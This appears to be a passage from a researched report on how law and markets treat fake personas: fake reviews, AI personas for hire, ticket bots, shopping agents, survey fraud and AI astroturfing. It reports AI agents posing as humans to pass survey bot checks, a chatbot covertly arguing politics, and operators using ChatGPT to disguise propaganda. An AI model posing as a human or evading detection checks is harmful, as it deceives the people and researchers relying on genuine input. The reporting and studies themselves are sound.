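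The largest sum, $100 million, came from a case about suppressed reviews and other allegations, so it would be misleading to cite it as a penalty for fake reviewers. The fast-fashion retailer SHEIN agreed in November 2026 to pay the money to compensate customers, according to Newsroom America's *SHEIN to Pay $100 Million to Settle FTC Allegations* (2026). The FTC alleged that SHEIN had suppressed negative reviews, which presumably came from real customers. It also alleged that SHEIN broke shipping promises, made it too difficult to resolve problems with purchases, and misled people about its suppliers and the origin of its cotton. The FTC's announcement did not divide the money among these claims. Hooke's *Shopped at Shein?* (2026) reports that the settlement was still a proposal in early December.

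### Rytr and the makers of review-writing tools

On the day it sent the warning letters, the FTC also withdrew its order against Rytr, which sells an AI writing assistant. Rytr had offered a "Testimonial & Review" feature, but it did not post the reviews, and its subscribers decided what to do with the text. The dispute was about whether a company can be liable for supplying a tool well suited to deception.

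The FTC sued Rytr in September 2024, a few weeks before the Rule took effect, under the general ban on unfair and deceptive practices. Rytr was one of five companies in a sweep called "Operation AI Comply", according to Reed Smith's *Rewriting Rytr*. According to Hogan Lovells' *In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr order for burdening AI innovation*, the FTC reasoned that Rytr's review-writing feature could produce genuine-sounding reviews from minimal input, and that some subscribers had used it to generate tens of thousands of them. The FTC concluded that the feature's "likely only use" was to help people post fake reviews. Rytr settled in December 2024 without admitting liability and agreed not to offer any service that generates reviews or testimonials.

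The FTC relied partly on the theory that Rytr had given its subscribers the "means and instrumentalities" to deceive, according to JD Supra's *FTC Reopens and Vacates Prior Order Against AI Writing Tool Provider*. The FTC had used the same theory against Devumi in 2019, when all five commissioners approved the settlement. The theory fits Devumi better because it is hard to think of an honest reason to buy fake followers, while a real customer might well want help writing a review.

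Two Republican commissioners dissented from the Rytr order for roughly this reason. One of them, Andrew Ferguson, warned against treating an AI tool as illegal merely because someone might misuse it. By December 2025, Ferguson chaired the FTC and the only other sitting commissioner was also a Republican, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FTC Vacates Consent Order Against AI Company Rytr* (2025). They set the order aside. Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order* reports that they found that the alleged facts did not amount to a violation, and that the order did not benefit consumers and unduly burdened AI innovation. This was the FTC's first action under the instruction in President Trump's AI Action Plan to review its past orders.

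The FTC's consumer protection director, Christopher Mufarrige, argued that condemning a tool because of potential misuse is "inconsistent with the law and ordered liberty", as quoted in MLex's *US FTC sets aside Rytr order, says it unduly burdens AI innovation* (2025). This is a good argument against barring a company from offering any review-writing service, as the 2024 order did to Rytr. A service that only rewrites facts the customer supplies seems harmless.

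But it doesn't fully answer the original complaint. If a subscriber types a few words and receives a detailed review, most of the details must have come from the program, so the review will usually be inaccurate even if the customer is real. A subscriber who generated tens of thousands of reviews also can't have been reviewing only their own purchases. They could in principle have been testing the feature or discarding the text, so it would have helped to know how many of these reviews were posted on a website. A narrower order could have let Rytr keep the feature if it stopped inventing details and limited how many reviews each subscriber could generate.

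The Rule probably does not fill the gap. It defines a consumer review as a review that someone has submitted and a website has published, so text that stays in a writing tool doesn't seem to qualify. While the FTC was drafting the Rule, the US Chamber of Commerce asked it to say that the law does not expressly make companies liable for assisting other people's deception, but the FTC declined to address this.

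The FTC's decision to set aside its order against Rytr does not protect people who post fake reviews. The agency said at the time that it would continue to pursue those who use AI to break the law, according to Wiggin and Dana's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr LLC Final Order*. Four months later, it took action against TruHeight.

### AI personas for hire

A firm that runs AI personas to promote other companies' products is harder to defend than Rytr, because it posts the messages itself. One such marketing firm runs fellside_jen, the invented hillwalker who recommends a rain jacket. The FTC would probably treat Jen's posts as testimonials rather than reviews, because a hillwalking forum is not mainly a review site. A testimonial is an advertisement that readers are likely to take for a customer's experience. The Rule bans creating or selling one from a customer who doesn't exist, and the FTC's staff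 say that advertising agencies, public relations firms and review brokers can be liable.

The jacket's maker would also be liable if it caused the posts to appear and knew or should have known that Jen was invented. The EU's AI disclosure rules are less strict, because a company that leaves such decisions to its agency may have no duty under them. The forum's owner would not be liable for posts about somebody else's jacket that it neither wrote nor bought. If the firm ran forty personas that liked and commented on one another's posts, those likes and comments could also count as fake indicators of influence.

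The FTC's staff say that companies may use AI avatars in marketing, and they discuss TikTok's ready-made "Symphony Avatars" as an example. But an avatar may not deliver a fake testimonial. Calling Jen a virtual influencer would therefore not help the firm, because her story about a leaking shoulder seam would still be false.

Advertising the service openly would make the firm's position worse. A sales page that promises personas nobody will recognise as AI is good evidence that the firm knew it was deceiving people, and the FTC would need to prove that knowledge to obtain civil penalties. The firm's liability is less clear if it sells only the software and the jacket's maker runs Jen itself. The firm would then look more like Rytr, although software built to pose as a satisfied customer has fewer honest uses than a writing assistant.

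No regulator appears to have brought a public case against a firm for selling AI personas of this kind. TruHeight and Premium Home Service allegedly used invented people to promote themselves, and the ten companies that received warning letters remain unnamed. A rival jacket maker who discovered Jen could not sue under the Rule, because it gives private parties no right to do so. The rival would have to persuade the FTC to act or sue under another law.

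## How have markets dealt with bots that act as buyers, customers or survey respondents?

Fake buyers, customers and survey respondents mostly deceive businesses, such as a ticket seller trying to ration seats or a bank buying a startup, whereas fake reviewers deceive shoppers. In the United States, the consequences have ranged from seven years in prison to a financial penalty that the offender mostly did not have to pay.

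### Ticket brokers and the BOTS Act

A ticket broker who wants more seats than the seller allows has to pose as many separate buyers. The Better Online Ticket Sales Act of 2016, or BOTS Act, bans getting around the technical controls that ticket sellers use to enforce posted purchase limits or keep their queues in order. It also bans reselling tickets that someone obtained by knowingly evading those controls, according to the Justice Department's announcement of the first cases. The government has to prove only that the broker got past the controls, not that the seller believed the buyers were separate people. Fines can reach about $53,000 each time a broker exceeds a limit, according to WSOC-TV's *US government tries to crack down on alleged resale ticket schemes* (2026).

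Those first cases, in 2021, were against three New York brokers who had allegedly bought more than 150,000 tickets. The FTC alleged that they used software to find and reserve tickets, other software to hide their internet addresses, and hundreds of fictitious Ticketmaster accounts. The judgments came to more than $31 million, but the brokers had to pay only $3.7 million because they could not afford the full amount. One of them, Concert Specials, took in $13.7 million between 2017 and 2019, according to MediaPost, and paid about 11% of that. The payment would be a larger share of its profit, since it had to buy the tickets first.

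The FTC next sued a broker in August 2025, more than four years later. The National Consumers League welcomed the case and pointed out that it was only the second time in nearly a decade that the agency had enforced the Act.

The FTC alleged that Key Investment Group, a Maryland broker, bought at least 379,776 tickets in just over a year for nearly $57 million and resold some of them for about $64 million. The US District Court for the District of Maryland, summarising the same complaint in *Federal Trade Commission v. Key Investment Group LLC* (2026), gave much lower figures of 107,265 tickets and about $5.7 million in revenue, so the two sets of figures may cover different purchases. Both sources give the same figures for one Taylor Swift concert, for which Key allegedly used 49 accounts to buy 273 tickets. That averages fewer than six tickets per account, so no single account needed to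 break the tour's six-ticket limit.

Key said it had never used bots. A spokesperson quoted by PYMNTS accused the FTC of turning a law against malicious software "into a weapon against legitimate businesses and consumers". In April 2026 the judge refused to dismiss the case, noting that the Act's operative text applies to "any person" and never uses the word "bots". He reasoned that people working together could do the same harm as a program. Two senators, one of whom had drafted the law, supported this reading.

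At that stage the court had to assume the FTC's allegations were true, and it did not decide whether Ticketmaster had condoned Key's purchases. The resellers' constitutional challenge was still pending in May 2026, when the FTC asked the judge to reconsider his refusal to end it, according to Law360's *Federal Trade Commission v. Key Investment Group LLC et al*.

The court's reading matters because brokers can replace software with cheap labour. In July 2026 the FTC settled with Elite Events, which had allegedly employed hundreds of people, many of them abroad, to buy tickets for more than 2,400 events. The settlement imposed a penalty of more than $10.7 million, but the owners must pay only $300,000 because they could not afford the rest. It also permanently bars them from buying tickets with a card or account in anyone else's name, which may be more of a burden than the payment.

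The largest case so far is against REPS & Company, a San Diego broker that the Justice Department sued in October 2026. Alston (2026), in *Broker Sued for Allegedly Buying 18.5 Million Concert Tickets for Resale Purposes*, reports that the company allegedly spent more than $1.3 billion on tickets and made nearly $121 million from reselling them. That is only about $6.50 a ticket, but popular shows were far more profitable. For a Beyoncé concert in Kansas City, REPS allegedly bought 7,624 tickets through about 1,300 accounts and made $833,323, or about $109 a ticket. Giacomazzo (2026), in *Ticket Broker Used 1,300 Accounts to Make $833K Off One Beyoncé Concert*, adds that prosecutors described overseas workers and an internal guide called the "Error Bible". REPS had not publicly responded by mid-October. If the government wins, REPS's profits will presumably make it harder for the company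 to claim it can't pay, as Elite Events did.

The FTC has also sued Ticketmaster. Inside Privacy's *FTC Sues Live Nation and Ticketmaster for Deceptive Pricing Tactics* describes an alleged internal review which found that five brokers controlled 6,345 Ticketmaster accounts and held 246,407 tickets. According to the complaint, the company decided against outside identity checks in 2021 because they were "too effective" and could hurt revenue. The FTC argues that Ticketmaster itself broke the BOTS Act by failing to stop the brokers. A judge ruled in September 2026 that Ticketmaster must face the lawsuit, according to Houghton's *Ticketmaster Must Face FTC Ticket Resale Lawsuit Judge Rules* (2026).

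Joe Berchtold, president of Ticketmaster's parent company, Live Nation, has said the company was hit with three times as much bot traffic as ever before. A seller can be harmed by such an attack and still profit from brokers, who pay full price for every ticket. If the FTC is right, Ticketmaster, much like a dating site that runs its own fake members, was best placed to see the false accounts and had a financial reason to leave them open.

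### Amazon v. Perplexity

A shopping agent that acts for one real customer is harder to object to than a broker posing as hundreds of customers. Perplexity's Comet browser includes an assistant that can browse Amazon and buy things through the customer's password-protected account. Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that Perplexity's AI products were not authorised to use the Amazon store. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) reports that Perplexity declined to use a "user-agent string" (a short label that software sends to a website) that would have let Amazon identify and block the assistant.

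Amazon sued Perplexity over Comet in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law against unauthorised access to computers, and a similar California law. It argued that a shop may decide which software can access its site, even if a customer has authorised that software. Amazon also said that Comet broke its terms of service, worsened the shopping experience and created privacy risks. EMARKETER's *AI shopping agents may be harder to shut out of ecommerce sites* mentions a more concrete problem, which is that Amazon has to filter out page views by AI before it charges advertisers. In April 2026 Amazon called the tool "a textbook violation" of the law, according to *Amazon Urges 9th Circ. To Uphold Block On Perplexity AI Bot* (Konnath, 2026).

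Perplexity has long compared its assistants to human ones, and a customer who sends a human assistant to a shop does not normally need the shop's permission. It also argued that Amazon had suffered no real harm. The Knight First Amendment Institute and the ACLU, two civil-liberties groups, urged the appeals court to reject Amazon's broad reading of the computer fraud laws, according to the institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity’s AI Agents*.

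The district court granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, an order that blocks conduct while a case continues, on March 9, 2026. It found that Perplexity probably needed Amazon's authorisation even if it had the customer's, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026).

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, put that order on hold and then overturned it on August 4. The court based its reasoning on how the assistant takes screenshots on the customer's computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. It concluded that the assistant "cannot operate wholly independently", in a passage quoted by ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026). The court therefore found that the customer accessed Amazon's computers with the assistant's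 help, and that Amazon was unlikely to show that Perplexity had done so. WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) describes this as the first federal appeals ruling on how the computer fraud law applies to such agents.

The judges also thought an injunction would burden Perplexity unnecessarily and hold back a new technology. But they limited the ruling to the facts before them and said it did not settle liability in other legal contexts, according to Retail Insight Network. The case went back to the district court.

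The ruling does not settle whether a shopping agent may hide what it is. Liability under the computer fraud law depends on who entered a computer and whether they had permission, so Amazon's complaint that the assistant did not identify itself mattered little once the court decided that the customer was the one entering. Amazon can presumably still close the accounts of customers who break its terms, if it can tell which of them are using an agent. The reasoning might not protect an agent that keeps shopping on a company's servers for days without its user. It also would not help a fan who told an agent to buy forty concert tickets through invented accounts, because the BOTS Act applies to fans as well as brokers.

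### The startup with four million students

Charlie Javice founded Frank, a startup that helped American students apply for financial aid, and sold it to JPMorgan Chase in 2021 for $175 million. She faked records showing that Frank had more than four million customers, when it had fewer than 300,000, according to the Associated Press' *Charlie Javice sentenced to seven years in prison*.

These customers only had to exist in a data set, without posting or buying anything, until JPMorgan asked for the list so that it could start marketing to them. According to the FDIC OIG, the watchdog of the agency that insures US bank deposits, Javice then gave the bank data that she and a colleague, Olivier Amar, had bought on the open market for a small fraction of what JPMorgan had paid for Frank.

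A jury convicted Javice and Amar of conspiracy, wire fraud, bank fraud and securities fraud in March 2025 after a six-week trial, according to the Justice Department's *Startup CEO Charlie Javice Sentenced To 85 Months In Prison*. In September, Judge Alvin Hellerstein sentenced Javice to 85 months; prosecutors had asked for 12 years. He also ordered her to forfeit $22.4 million and to pay, jointly with Amar, $287.5 million in restitution, more than one and a half times what JPMorgan paid for Frank. The judge told Javice that "Markets require honesty", but he also criticised the bank's checks before the purchase, according to Fortune (2025).

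In a similar-sounding case, a federal grand jury indicted Abraham Shafi, founder of the messaging app IRL, for lying about paying users to download the app, according to Commsrisk. IRL was once valued at $1.2 billion. Users who are paid to install an app are still real people, so the charge does not establish that IRL's users were fake.

### Fabricated survey answers

Companies that commission market research pay a research firm for a file of responses and rarely meet the respondents. In April 2025 federal prosecutors in New Hampshire unsealed an indictment of eight people linked to two such firms, Op4G and Slice, for allegedly selling fabricated data. The firms billed clients about $10 million for bogus responses over roughly a decade, according to Daily Research News Online's *Eight Charged in US Court with $10m Survey Fraud* (2025). According to Research Live's *Eight charged with survey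 fraud in US*, the scheme allegedly began in 2014, when three senior leaders at Op4G wanted to increase the company's revenue.

The Justice Department charged all eight with conspiracy to commit wire fraud, a general offence that requires no law about bots or surveys. At least three have pleaded guilty, including Frank Hayden, one of the three Op4G leaders, whose sentencing the judge scheduled for May 12, 2026 (Justice Department, *Illinois Man Pleads Guilty for Role in International Fraudulent Market Survey Conspiracy*). Ryan Stoudt was the third to plead guilty, with sentencing set for June 25 (Justice Department, *Third Man Pleads Guilty*).

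Most survey cheating is probably on a much smaller scale than this. The psychologist Leib Litman investigated responses that looked as if bots had written them, and traced them to people abroad who spoke little English and wanted the payment. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, he found social networks where people traded tips on getting into surveys, and Facebook posts offering worker accounts for sale. Prosecutors are unlikely to pursue someone in another country over the fee for one questionnaire.

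### AI agents that answer surveys

People who answer surveys in a language they barely speak tend to leave signs of it, whereas a language model writes fluently and can give consistent answers. To test how much difference this makes, Sean Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, built an AI agent that took surveys on its own while posing as a human respondent. He ran it against the checks researchers use to remove careless or automated answers, and published the study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) in November 2025.

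Those checks included instructions that respondents had to follow exactly, logic puzzles, and "reverse shibboleth" questions, which machines can typically answer but most people cannot, so a correct answer looks suspicious. The agent passed 99.8% of the time, according to the abstract quoted in Kiwiblog's *AI and online panels* (2025). Westwood concluded in the abstract, also reprinted in the DC Sociological Society's *An AI threat to online survey research?* (2025), that researchers can no longer assume "that a coherent response is a human response". He also warned that an operator could easily program such agents to push a poll's results in a chosen direction, according to Euronews' *AI poses ‘existential threat’ to polling* (2025).

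The study shows that an agent can get through, but not how many already do, which is what survey firms have mostly argued about. Within days, Verasight replied in *Solving the “existential threat of large language models to online survey research”* (2025) that the problem was serious but that solutions exist. It added that AI agents answer substantive questions differently from humans, so undetected ones could bias the results. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) were more critical, arguing that Westwood and others overstated their case and treated distinct risks as one. PNAS rejected their reply in May 2026, and they published it themselves. They disclosed that one of them works for Prolific, a company that recruits survey respondents, and that Rothschild used to advise it.

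Prolific also paid for the most useful count so far, which used the company's own detection tool. Fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 survey companies contained text that a human probably did not write, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*. At a 13th company, the tool flagged around 16% of 400 responses, or about 64, which is more than at the other 12 companies combined.

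Prolific benefits if customers believe that online surveys are still sound. Its tool could also miss an agent built to avoid it, or flag a real person who pasted in a chatbot's answer. Even so, the gap between the companies is large enough to suggest that a researcher's choice of supplier matters a great deal. About one answer in six from the 13th company was suspect, which its clients could not have learned from an industry average.

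### Why a bank gets more help than a concertgoer

JPMorgan had a contract, a stated number of customers and a price it had paid because it relied on that number. It could compare the number with the customer list it received, and it could afford the lawyers and investigators to do so. Op4G's clients at least had invoices that billed them for answers from real people. These records make it easier to show that the seller lied and that the buyer lost money, which is most of what a fraud prosecutor has to prove.

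A fan who missed a Beyoncé concert has nothing comparable. She had no dealings with the broker unless she later bought from it, and she can't show that she would otherwise have got one of the broker's 7,624 seats. The ticket seller did deal with the broker, but it received its full price. That leaves the government to punish the broker with civil penalties, which the broker may be unable to pay. The money from the 2021 cases went to the US Treasury, not to fans.

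The victim's resources only partly explain these outcomes. Javice told a specific lie in a single sale worth $175 million, which would probably have led to prison whoever the buyer was. She may never pay most of the restitution she owes the bank, but a lack of money does not shorten a prison sentence, whereas it did reduce Elite Events' penalty. Amazon had more resources than any other company in these cases and still lost its injunction. Its customers had given the assistant access, and the appeals court was not persuaded that the assistant had done Amazon much harm.

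Contracts may be the easiest of these advantages to copy. A university that pays for 1,000 human respondents can require the supplier by contract to refund the payment for any answers that turn out to come from AI. This doesn't protect someone who reads the resulting poll in a newspaper, because they have no contract with the supplier or the university.

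## What has been done about fake citizens in politics?

A public agency that invites comments on a proposed rule is about as exposed to deception as a newspaper reader looking at a bad poll. It has no contract with the people who write in and usually knows little about them beyond a name and an address. Yet officials may vote differently because thousands of people seem to care. The largest known fraud of this kind took place in 2017, five years before ChatGPT was released.

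### The net neutrality comments

In 2017, the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) proposed repealing its 2015 net neutrality rules, which barred internet providers from blocking or slowing particular websites or charging them for faster delivery. The FCC received more than 22 million comments on the proposal. New York's attorney general, Letitia James, concluded in 2021 that nearly 18 million of them were fake, according to Law & Crime's *The FCC Received 22 Million Comments*.

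Broadband for America, an industry group, paid for the campaign that produced about 8.5 million of the fakes. Arbel (2021), in *New York Attorney General*, puts the cost at $4.2 million and notes that the group's website lists AT&T and Comcast among its members. Internal documents show that the organisers wanted to give the FCC's chairman, Ajit Pai, "volume and intellectual cover" for the repeal.

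The campaign hired "lead generators", firms that collect people's contact details for marketers, to recruit real supporters. They were supposed to do this mostly by placing an invitation to join next to an unrelated offer, such as a discounted children's film or a free trial of a male enhancement product. Nearly all of them instead took names and addresses they already had and falsely reported that these people had agreed to comment. One firm used personal details stolen in a data breach and posted online. A comment urging repeal appeared under the name of Kenneth Langsam of Nassau County, New York, who had died seven years earlier.

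Fake comments also came from the other side. A 19-year-old college student in California submitted more than 7.7 million in favour of net neutrality, and James did not establish who sent another 1.6 million. Slightly more of the fake comments supported the rules than opposed them, and the FCC still repealed the rules, so it is hard to argue that the fakes decided the outcome. But they gave the repeal's supporters a large number to quote and buried the roughly four million real comments.

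Six lead generators settled with James. The table combines figures from Law & Crime and Insurance Journal (2023).

| Firm | Year | Fake responses on net neutrality | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluent | 2021 | about 4.8 million | $3.7 million |
| Opt-Intelligence and React2Media | 2021 | about 580,000 | $700,000 together |
| LCX | 2023 | 1.5 million | $500,000 |
| Ifficient | 2023 | more than 840,000 | $85,000 |
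| Lead ID | 2023 | 1.5 million | $30,000 |

Techdirt's *NY AG doles out wrist slap fine to companies* (2023) calls the second round of fines, which totaled $615,000, a slap on the wrist. That description seems fair for Lead ID, whose fine came to two cents per invented supporter. But the six firms together paid about $5 million, more than the industry had spent on the whole campaign. They may still have profited, because several had done similar work for other clients. LCX, for example, had also fabricated responses for about 900,000 comments to two federal environmental and energy agencies.

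The broadband companies paid nothing. James found no evidence that they or their lobbying firm had "direct knowledge" of the fraud, so she did not find that they had broken New York law. But she found that the organisers had ignored warning signs and hidden the industry's involvement. A "should have known" standard, like the one for businesses that buy fake reviews, would have made those warning signs legally relevant. Fight for the Future, a digital-rights group, wanted criminal charges against the campaign's funders, according to Route Fifty's *3 Companies Settle Over Millions of Fake Comments* (2021). The student was not part of any settlement either.

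In 2017 the FCC's website had few defences, if any, against automated comments. James recommended CAPTCHA tests (the puzzles that websites use to screen out bots) as a minimum. She also wanted agencies to make intermediaries name themselves and anyone who helped produce the comments. A CAPTCHA might have slowed the student down, but it would have done less to stop a firm with millions of real names and a paying client. The naming requirement would have been more useful against such a firm, because FCC staff could have learned from it that more than a third of their comments came from a handful of marketing firms.

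### AI-assisted letters in California

In June 2025 the board of the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution in and around Los Angeles, voted 7–5 against a plan to put fees on new gas furnaces and water heaters. The agency had received more than 20,000 emails opposing the plan. According to GovTech's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, the agency normally receives only a handful of comments on an agenda item.

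Public records showed that the emails came through CiviClick, a company that advertises an "AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform". A public affairs consultant, Matt Klink, took credit for the campaign but did not answer questions about who had paid for it. CiviClick's chief executive said the company had contacted more than half a million people from its "database of advocates". If so, about 4% of them wrote in, which is possible for people already on an advocacy list, so the number of emails doesn't prove fraud by itself.

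The agency's cybersecurity staff asked a small sample of the supposed senders whether they had sent the email or authorised someone else to send it. Only five answered. Two said yes, and three said they knew nothing about it. The agency considered this too little to draw a conclusion, and five answers are indeed too few to estimate the number of fakes. People who discover a letter in their name may be more likely to reply than people who wrote one, and some who denied sending the email may have clicked through a form and forgotten it. But three denials out of five were surely reason to contact a few hundred more people, by phone if necessary.

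It is also unclear what the AI did. CiviClick offers AI "message assistance" for writing custom letters instead of identical form letters. If a resident asked for such a letter and approved it, the comment is hers, even if AI worded it. If she didn't, the varied wording makes the fraud harder to notice. In 2017 the data scientist Jeff Kao found more than a million suspicious net neutrality comments because somebody had assembled them from interchangeable phrases, a pattern that a language model need not leave.

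Agency insiders thought the emails had almost certainly influenced the board. But a federal prosecutor had also threatened a legal challenge, and Klink said almost 40 local governments opposed the plan. Two board members would have had to change sides for it to pass.

In March 2026, state lawmakers asked California's attorney general to investigate an AI astroturf campaign (CleanTechnica, *California lawmakers urge attorney general to investigate AI astroturf campaign*, 2026). In a similar dispute in the San Francisco area, advocates alleged that an industry coalition had used another AI platform, Speak4, to email air-quality officials in residents' names without their consent (CleanTechnica, *Advocates call for investigation into AI campaign*, 2026).

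An agency could prevent some of this by emailing every commenter a link to confirm the comment. An operator who had also created the email addresses could click the links, so this would do more to stop operators from impersonating real residents than from inventing fake ones.

### The Russian bot farm

A state attorney general may have nobody to settle with when the operator is abroad. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Leads Efforts Among Federal, International, and Private Sector Partners* (2024) announced action in July against a Russian "bot farm", a large set of fake accounts under common control. The state broadcaster RT developed it, and Russia's security service, the FSB, operated it. They used AI to create fictitious people, often supposed Americans, whose accounts posted in support of the Russian government.

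US authorities seized two domain names and searched 968 accounts on X, formerly Twitter. The operators had used the domains to run their own email addresses, which they needed to register accounts, so they could no longer add accounts in the same way. X suspended the remaining bot accounts. American, Canadian and Dutch agencies published a technical description of the software so that other platforms could look for it.

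The authorities announced no arrests, and the operators presumably kept working from Russia. A new domain costs a few dollars, and AI can write a new set of fake biographies for almost nothing. Building accounts that people trust still takes time, so repeated takedowns may keep such networks small without ending them.

### What an AI developer can see

AI developers can close a foreign operator's accounts without a warrant. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on October 8, 2026, describes two campaigns that used ChatGPT, one Russian and one Iranian.

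Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that Russian operators ran a fake research centre in Latin America and hired local people who apparently did not know who they were working for. Iranian operators invented seven journalists and got nearly 100 articles published or republished in about a dozen outlets. They also generated batches of social media comments, which attracted few likes, views or replies.

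NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that stories placed in established outlets seemed to reach more people than fake social media accounts did. In one case, Russian operators said they had posed as a Peruvian education authority and tricked schools into holding events about Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whose movement killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian outlet reported that one event took place. After a Polish outlet picked up the story, a far-right member of the European Parliament suggested banning Bandera's supporters from entering the country.

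The Russians used ChatGPT mostly to write progress reports for their superiors, which helped OpenAI catch them. A social media platform can see the finished posts and the technical traces of the accounts that publish them, while an AI developer can also see the instructions and drafts. In this case, OpenAI could read memos explaining what the posts were for.

Developers can also trace an operator across platforms. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes users who wrote to ChatGPT in Russian and told it to hide any linguistic clues that they were Russian. OpenAI traced the resulting posts to X, LinkedIn, Facebook, Substack and Telegram, each of which would have seen only the posts on its own site. Models also sometimes refuse to write the content. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes operators who posed as Chinese students, mothers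 and workers living in the United States. ChatGPT refused their requests for personal attacks on the Chinese dissident Li Ying.

But a developer sees little beyond its own product. OpenAI could not identify who was behind the Iranian campaign, although it looked like the work of a commercial firm. OpenAI doesn't allow access from Russia, but the Russian operators got in by hiding their location. Operators who lose their accounts can also move to a competitor. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) links an operation that Anthropic had exposed to the actor behind one that OpenAI had disrupted the year before. If an operator runs a downloadable model on its own computers, no developer can read the prompts.

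The memos are also better evidence of what the operators wanted than of what they achieved, because in some of them the Russians took credit for events they had not caused.

### Prison in South Korea and an acquittal in New Hampshire

South Korean courts have sent prominent people to prison for faking public opinion. Before the 2012 presidential election, officers of the National Intelligence Service posted comments online in support of the ruling party's candidate. In 2018 the Supreme Court upheld a four-year sentence for Won Sei-hoon, who led the agency when its officers posted the comments.

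In a second case, Kim Dong-won, a blogger who called himself Druking, used a program named KingCrab to click "like" or "dislike" on comments under news stories, mainly on Naver, South Korea's largest web portal. This pushed the comments he favoured to the top, where readers would take them for the popular view. Kim received three years in prison, partly for illegal political funding. Kim Kyoung-soo, a provincial governor and close ally of President Moon Jae-in, received two years for conspiring with him and lost his office when the Supreme Court upheld the sentence in 2021. He maintained his innocence, and Moon's successor pardoned him in December 2022, a few months before his release date.

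The main offence in the Druking case was obstructing the portals' business by interfering with their computer systems, so prosecutors did not have to show that any voter had changed their mind, which would have been nearly impossible. The operators were also in South Korea, where police could seize their computers and question them.

Among the American cases, the heaviest penalty on an individual was for imitating a real politician. Two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary in January 2024, thousands of voters received a call from a voice that sounded like President Biden's, telling them to save their vote for November. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, admitted arranging the calls. The FCC fined him $6 million, more than the six lead generators paid in total for millions of fake comments.

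The fine was for falsifying the caller ID, which displayed the phone number of a former state party chair, so the FCC did not have to decide whether imitating Biden was illegal in itself. New Hampshire also charged Kramer with voter suppression and impersonating a candidate, but a jury acquitted him on every count in June 2025. He said he had wanted to warn people about AI, and his lawyers argued that the primary was not a real election because the national Democratic Party had not sanctioned it. The acquittal did not cancel the fine, but the FCC cannot collect such a fine itself, so the Justice Department has to sue Kramer if he refuses to pay.

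### What the First Amendment allows

American governments cannot ban fake citizens outright, because the Constitution protects much anonymous political speech and even some lies. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the Supreme Court overturned a $100 fine on Margaret McIntyre, who had handed out unsigned leaflets opposing a school tax. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), it struck down a law against lying about military medals. Most of the justices concluded that a statement does not lose all protection just because it is false, though they accepted that the government can punish fraud.

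Suppose a consultant posts against gas-heater fees as "Dave from Riverside." If Dave is a real person who never agreed to this, a state can treat the post as impersonation, much as New York did with the net neutrality comments. If the consultant invented Dave, he can compare himself to McIntyre, who also expressed her political views without giving her name. The comparison is weaker if he invents forty such people, because he then also misrepresents how many people hold the view. The Supreme Court has not decided whether that difference justifies a ban.

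Sending Dave's letter to a federal agency would be riskier for the consultant than posting it on a forum, because knowingly making a materially false statement to the federal government can be a crime.

Disclosure requirements are more likely to survive in court than bans. In *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld a requirement that certain political advertisements name their sponsor. California's bot law takes this approach by letting an operator use a bot to sway a vote if the operator discloses the bot. A law requiring every political account to reveal its owner's name would be much closer to the one the Court struck down in *McIntyre*.

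The Russian bot farm was legally easier to act against. The Supreme Court held in 2020 that foreign organisations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights, and the Justice Department relied on sanctions and money-laundering laws, which it applied to how the operators had obtained and paid for the domains. Private companies have even more freedom to act because the First Amendment restricts only the government, so X and OpenAI can close Dave's account whether or not a state could punish the person behind it.

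### How much hidden persuasion changes minds

In most experiments on AI persuasion, people talk with an AI that openly argues for something. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, compared this with hidden persuasion by randomly assigning 3,160 people to three groups. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. Another used an ordinary chatbot. The third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

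Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because chatbot users don't have to sit through an argument about politics.

This is fairly reassuring about a lone agent that works its politics into everyday conversation, as fellside_jen does with her jacket, but it is much weaker evidence about fake crowds. Each participant used a single chatbot, presumably knowing that it was one, and nobody made them believe that most of their neighbours disagreed with them. In Chen's experiment with abstract shapes, agents gained influence by making up a large part of the group. The Velez experiment also measured the opinions of ordinary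 users, whereas Broadband for America was trying to give a regulator an excuse.

Posing as a person may make an AI less persuasive in any one conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that AI beat champion debaters by about 4 percentage points, even after the debaters had practised against it. The advantage disappeared when the AI had to keep its messages to about 50 words and take about a minute and a half to reply. An undisclosed agent has to accept roughly those limits, since a 300-word answer in under a second would reveal that it is an AI. It would still be as persuasive as a trained debater, and would cost much less than the £30 an hour that the debaters earned before bonuses.

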